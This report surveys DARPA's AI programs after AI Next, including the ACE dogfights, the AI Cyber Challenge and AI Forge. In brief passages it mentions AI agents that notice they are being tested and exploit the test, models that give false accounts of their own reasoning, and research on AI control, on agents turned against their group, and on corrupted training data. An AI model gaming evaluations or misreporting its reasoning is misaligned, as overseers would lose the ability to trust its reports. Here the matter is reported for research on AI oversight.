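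DARPA then had AI programs fly the X-62A, an F-16 that engineers had modified to imitate other aircraft (DARPA, 2023). The team retrained the AI daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the tests. In April 2024 the Pentagon announced that the X-62A had flown the first dogfight between an AI and a human pilot using real F-16s. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could turn off the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

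The Pentagon had not disclosed who won when DefenseScoop (2024) reported the announcement. ACE's program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told Breaking Defense that asking who won missed much of what the team had tested. That is reasonable for a safety experiment, but the score would still be useful, since the Pentagon publicized the one from 2020.

The Pentagon said the team used new ways of training and testing the AI "in advance of formal verification methods," so the flights did not depend on the kind of proof that Assured Autonomy was developing. The team checked that the AI stayed within the aircraft's limits, avoided collisions and followed the rules for combat training. These checks and the safety pilots made the experiment possible, but they would not be enough for routine use. The commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School told Breaking Defense that there was no route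 to certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

Turek thought air combat was in some ways an easier problem than driving, because physics limits what an aircraft can do and no child will run out in front of it. The result may therefore be weak evidence of how well AI would control military ground vehicles.

It is also debatable how much of ACE's success belongs to AI Next. By Walker's definition, the campaign included all of DARPA's AI work, so ACE was part of it. But Highnam (2021), in slides for a defense conference, listed Assured Autonomy on the AI Next page and presented ACE separately. The Air Force Research Laboratory also invested several million dollars in the work, according to its article *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

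### Other uses

DARPA also used machine learning in prosthetic arms. The software translates nerve signals into movements and turns readings from the arm's sensors into signals that the wearer can feel. In 2019 Walker expected four patients to take such arms home for a year-long trial. Highnam noted that the software needed constant recalibration. Walker classified the technology as first-wave AI, while Highnam classified it as second-wave.

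Another program, Media Forensics, developed ways to detect manipulated images and video. It ran from 2016 to 2020 and passed its algorithms to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor, for assessment and demonstration. Because it began two years before AI Next, decisions made before the campaign contributed a good deal to its results.

In March 2019, Highnam told the Senate that DARPA had demonstrated analog processing of AI algorithms that was 1,000 times faster and 1,000 times more energy-efficient than the best digital processors. The campaign was only six months old, so most of that research must have been done before it began.

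### How AI spread through DARPA

AI's share of DARPA's programs more than doubled in about five years. Highnam estimated the share at one half in a March 2021 talk, which MeriTalk reported that week. Kathleen Fisher, then director of the Information Innovation Office, estimated it at 70 percent in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), and Turek repeated that figure in March 2024.

| Date | Official | Share of programs | What the official counted |
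|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Walker | 32% | AI-related programs |
| May 2019 | Highnam | About a third | Programs building, strengthening or aggressively applying AI |
| March 2021 | Highnam | About half | Projects using AI in some form |
| October 2023 | Fisher | About 70% | Programs involving AI "in some way or another" |
| March 2024 | Turek | About 70% | Programs with some AI, machine learning or autonomy |

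The definitions vary, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain. Turek's count included autonomy, and including that term nearly doubled Cornillie's estimate of Pentagon AI spending. The figures for 2021 also conflict. Highnam's slides that March listed more than 90 programs applying AI and 27 advancing it, which is close to half if DARPA still had about 250 programs. The April statement to the Senate listed "more than 60" applying AI and "more than 30" advancing it, or a little over a third.

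The Senate figures may have been out of date. The sentence with the "more than 60" count is almost identical to one in DARPA's 2018 press release. Both give the example of AI programs sharing radio frequencies, the subject of a contest that DARPA had planned to wind down by 2020. The slides are probably more reliable, and a large increase is likely under any of these definitions.

It is much less clear that AI Next caused the increase. Highnam called the spread "organic" and said research teams had moved to AI techniques "because they work and they work best," according to Johnson. If so, many would probably have done the same without the campaign. Machine learning was improving quickly, largely because of work outside DARPA.

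If AI Next included all of DARPA's AI work, as in Walker's definition, every team that adopted machine learning made the campaign look bigger, whatever the team's reasons. The share of programs using AI therefore can't show whether the campaign worked, and it doesn't measure reliability.

The campaign is more likely to have made a difference where companies had little reason to pay for the research. Turek made this argument about the dogfights, which had no obvious commercial purpose. It applies less well to GARD, since IBM had started its toolbox independently and Google researchers also worked on the defenses.

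Outside evaluations would help separate the campaign's effect from the general progress of AI. The public case for these programs rests largely on accounts from DARPA, its contractors and its military partners. Even Allen, who questioned Turek at CSIS, had worked at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when it was a customer for Media Forensics. The campaign's official page, which DARPA no longer maintains, describes the agency's goals in each of the five areas but not whether it met them.

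## What did DARPA do after AI Next?

DARPA's main AI initiatives after AI Next aimed to make AI dependable enough for military use, and they relied more on models built by private companies. In 2023 the agency started AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI that was much smaller than AI Next. That year it also started a two-year contest in which AI systems repaired software. In 2026 it launched AI Forge, which brings together universities, AI companies and government agencies.

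### Language models and the scaling question

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four years into AI Next. DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’* reports that Turek considered such models second-wave AI and said in March 2023 that he had not seen a successful example of the third wave. He found the models impressive but not reliable enough for life-or-death decisions.

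At the CSIS event a year later, Turek explained why many researchers expected much more from them. A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Experiments had shown that its predictions improve in a fairly regular way as developers enlarge it and train it on more data. The more speculative part of the argument is that, to keep improving, the model would have to form an internal model of the world, and that this would make it intelligent. If this is right, second-wave methods could produce the kind of explanatory model that Launchbury expected from the third wave, without anyone designing it.

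Turek still regarded this as a hypothesis. He did not know how far the approach could go, and he was skeptical that it guaranteed anything like human-level intelligence. He thought better algorithms would be critical. He also said he had never been so uncertain about the right technical approach, so he wanted DARPA to prepare for language models becoming broadly intelligent, but also to fund hybrids of statistics and rules. Hybrids might be easier to inspect, need less data, and run on military equipment with no internet connection. DARPA could hardly compete on scale anyway. Companies were training models on most of the internet, and Turek doubted that even the government's own data could match that.

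The models have since become much better at reasoning, and Launchbury's rating of statistical systems' reasoning as minimal is now badly out of date. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in the leading math contest for high-school students.

Dependability is harder to establish. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a June 2026 report on research needs, warned that today's standard tests do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in real use. Capable agents can also learn that they are being tested and exploit the test.

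So some third-wave abilities arrived, but mostly in a way DARPA had not expected. Companies scaled up statistical models and also kept improving how they trained them, so the Olympiad scores don't show that scale alone was enough. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved problems from the 2024 Olympiad, gives some support to DARPA's idea of combining the first two waves. It writes its proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed rules. Lean would count as first-wave AI in DARPA's scheme, although it is separate from the model. Models' ability to explain themselves has lagged behind, since a model can solve a hard problem and still give a false account of how it did so.

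DARPA has continued to fund hybrid systems. CLARA, a 2026 program, combines machine learning with automated reasoning because machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. The agency also chose 13 teams to develop an AI collaborator for mathematicians, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*. Turek told CSIS that DARPA often asks what would happen in five or ten years if it did nothing. By that test, the mathematics program may be harder to justify, because companies have made a great deal of progress in mathematics on their own.

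### AI Forward

DARPA had the idea for AI Forward before ChatGPT came out. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* sets out three themes. Foundational theory is about what a given kind of AI system can and cannot do, AI engineering is about building systems that work predictably outside the laboratory, and human-AI teaming is about making systems good partners for people with different backgrounds.

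Turek explained the engineering problem to DefenseScoop by comparing AI with bridges. Bridge engineers can calculate what load a beam will carry before they build anything, and they know how the parts will behave together. He said AI developers work as if they had to build the bridge, drive cars and trucks over it, and try another design if it fell down.

The initiative began with two workshops in the summer of 2023, one online and one in Boston. About 200 people from companies, universities and government took part. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Fisher says that government AI experts chose the participants from written applications. DARPA turned away people who only wanted to watch, because it thought an audience would make the participants less engaged. Participants wrote ideas on sticky notes, starting from prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if," and then worked on the promising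 ones in small groups. Some people were assigned to question whether an idea was possible.

The workshops produced about 800 ideas, many of them overlapping, which the participants narrowed to 35. They wrote three-page papers and made ten-minute videos about the results. Popular subjects included getting AI to understand people's intentions, describing social norms formally, and detecting attacks that use AI.

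Fisher called the format "wildly successful" and said participants had found it engaging. DARPA also used the ideas, which is a better measure of success. It planned to fund two AI Exploration projects and ended up with three, and it gave the workshop papers to its program managers as material for future programs.

The $2 billion figure on DARPA's AI Forward page refers to AI Next. DARPA does not appear to have published a funding total for AI Forward. The three projects used the same fast funding route as AI Next.

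DARPA also kept the goal of contextual reasoning, which it hoped would turn machines from tools into "true partners." But AI Forward had a narrower subject, trustworthiness, while AI Next had included work as varied as energy-efficient computing and security clearances. Outsiders also had more say at the start of AI Forward, because DARPA used its workshops to help decide what to fund. When Walker announced AI Next, its areas of work had already been chosen.

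### Friction, simulated teammates and an autonomous scientist

The most unusual of the three projects was Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT). Companies try to make chatbots as easy to use as possible, and DARPA worried that people would accept their answers without thinking. *FACT* describes software that would deliberately slow a conversation down when the stakes were high.

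The software would infer from the conversation so far what the person and the AI were each assuming. It would then estimate the consequences of acting on the AI's answer and point out hidden drawbacks or assumptions. It might ask whether the person had explored other options, or list its own assumptions and ask if they were valid.

Suppose an officer asks an AI for the fastest route for a supply convoy, and the AI assumes that a bridge is open. A FACT system should ask about the bridge before the officer sends the convoy, whereas an ordinary assistant might just give the route.

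DARPA had some reason to think this could help. Turek told CSIS that XAI had shown how strongly first impressions affect trust: people whose early experiences with an AI system went well tended to trust it too much, and people who started badly tended to trust it too little. A well-timed question might correct excessive trust. But if the software asks too often, people will probably learn to dismiss its questions, and in an emergency even a useful question causes delay. DARPA gives no results in its summary of FACT, so it is unclear whether the teams found a good balance.

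Researchers in the Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) program would use generative AI to simulate a variety of human teammates, then test how AI systems worked with them on tasks resembling military ones, according to DARPA's *EMHAT*. The researchers would measure how many tasks the team completed compared with a baseline, and how well the AI adapted to its simulated partners.

This could allow many more trials than testing with volunteers. But the simulated people would have to make the same mistakes as real people, including strange ones like those of the StarCraft players in the XAI study. DARPA does not appear to have published results from EMHAT either.

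Through Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci), DARPA sought to develop an "autonomous scientist" that could propose hypotheses, design experiments and track its own uncertainty, and offered up to $1 million for the work. Alvaro Velasquez, the program manager, wanted AI tools to succeed in science as they had in writing code, according to Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered ‘autonomous scientist’ to help researchers* (2023).

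DARPA's *FoundSci* stated that the AI systems of the time could not generate novel hypotheses to support scientific discovery. One reason was that people had to build in each field's background knowledge by hand. A later DARPA page, *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery*, lists the project as complete.

The field had changed a great deal by April 2026, when DARPA (2026) called for research on the mathematics of scientific discovery by groups of AI agents. DARPA wrote that AI-assisted discovery was continuing "to explode" and gave much of the credit to agents that write good code, citing a model from Anthropic as an example. Nothing in the call suggests that FoundSci contributed to this growth.

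### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA got much clearer results from the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2023–2025 contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the competitors access to their models, so DARPA didn't have to pay for a large language model of its own. Turek told CSIS that in return the companies would learn about a possible new use for their products.

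The organizers copied real open-source software and planted new flaws in the copies. Because the flaws were new, they were not in any language model's training data, and a system could not succeed by reproducing a published fix. It had to find each flaw and write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.

DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) gives the results of the final round, in which seven teams searched 54 million lines of code:

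| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| 70 planted flaws | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |
| Real flaws nobody had known about | 18 | 11 |

On average, a patch took 45 minutes and each successful task cost about $152. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize, and Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place.

These figures combine all the teams' results, so no single system necessarily did this well. DARPA's account also omits how often the systems reported flaws that didn't exist, which would affect how much work they saved a real maintainer. Even so, the figures are better evidence than most of what DARPA published about reliability under AI Next, because they include a known number of problems, a success rate and a cost. The 18 real flaws are especially persuasive because the organizers had not planted them.

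The contest is also relevant to the argument about combining rules and statistics. Fisher said many competitors were skeptical of AI at first and expected traditional program analysis, which examines code by fixed methods, to win. They came to think AI added a great deal. Before the final, Turek had suggested that the best systems might use both, since software's symbols follow strict rules but software also contains patterns a language model can learn.

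All seven finalists released their systems publicly, and Trail of Bits made a version that runs on a laptop. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, to reward teams for getting their tools into critical infrastructure. Even after a team finds a flaw in a contest, the people who maintain the software still have to accept the patch.

### AI Forge

AI Forge began with *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), in which the White House called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability (understanding how AI systems reach their results), AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA's partners on AI Forge are the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

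In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The discussions led to the June report, which lists 15 research challenges, five in each area. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

The program is meant to cover problems that matter for national security but will not soon make money for companies. Matthew Marge, its manager, argued in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) that companies have the largest models and the most computing power, while universities do deep research and train new researchers. Some projects need both. His argument is weaker for interpretability, which AI companies already study on their own, than for military certification or old defense computer systems, which they have less reason to work on.

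The interpretability challenges are the closest to XAI. DARPA still wants users to be able to anticipate failures. XAI's teams mostly measured how explanations affected people. In the AI Forge report, DARPA instead asks researchers to identify which mechanism inside a model caused a decision and to predict how that mechanism will behave under stress. A researcher could test such a claim by altering the mechanism and checking whether the model's behavior changes as predicted.

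The systems are also harder to explain. XAI's teams usually explained one decision at a time, such as the label on an image or a move in a game. AI Forge also covers agents that make plans, use other software and update their own memory over many steps. An agent might fail because of a small error much earlier in the task. One challenge is to trace such failures without any access to the model's internals.

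Another challenge is to produce explanations automatically and adapt them to people in different jobs. XAI's managers had considered this out of reach, but DARPA now wants to do it at scale. It warns that automation could create "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. Allen had raised much the same objection with Turek in 2024. AI Forge makes this risk part of the research problem by requiring continuous checks on the explanations.

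That improves on XAI's approach, but if another AI system judges whether an explanation is true, researchers need to know when to trust its judgment. In its challenge on AI-run science, DARPA asks for ways to test whether automated evaluators are reliable.

The control challenges are about keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set. The robustness challenges extend beyond altered images, GARD's main focus, to attackers who adapt as they probe a system and to groups of agents in which some members have been turned against the rest. DARPA also accepts that probably nobody can guarantee the integrity of internet-scale training data, and it asks for ways to limit the damage that corrupted data can do.

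### The research forum

AI Forge funds research through a forum administered by the nonprofit Riverside Research. GovSignals, which operates the forum's online platform, describes the process in *About AI Forge*. Each cycle, a university can submit one five-page proposal on one challenge. A governing council chooses teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day," then picks the winners. Each project lasts 12 months, and teams are expected to release their work under open-source licenses.

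In *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (2026), Marge told universities to expect projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The forum capped first-cycle budgets at $1.5 million, excluding cloud computing. This cap is higher than the $1 million ceiling on AI Exploration awards, although the projects are shorter.

Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's request for information, according to the program's page, DARPA's *AI Forge*. The first cycle has closed, as GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* notes, and the challenges have already changed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine for the second cycle and adds a fourth area, AI assurance:

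| Area | Challenges in the June report | Challenges in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | None | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

Assurance covers checking scientific results from AI systems with more knowledge than human experts, and deciding whether a system is still trustworthy as conditions change. The June report had put the first under interpretability. The two challenges that remain under interpretability are predicting failures and establishing what caused them. Neither challenge's title mentions explaining a decision to the system's user, which was XAI's original purpose.

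DARPA's program page still lists three areas. The government has renamed NIST's CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions on the forum's "About" page, but no active projects or published results. The page still uses CAISI's old name, so those counts may be out of date. But universities had until 22 June 2026 to express interest, and each project runs for a year, so final results are unlikely before the second half of 2027.
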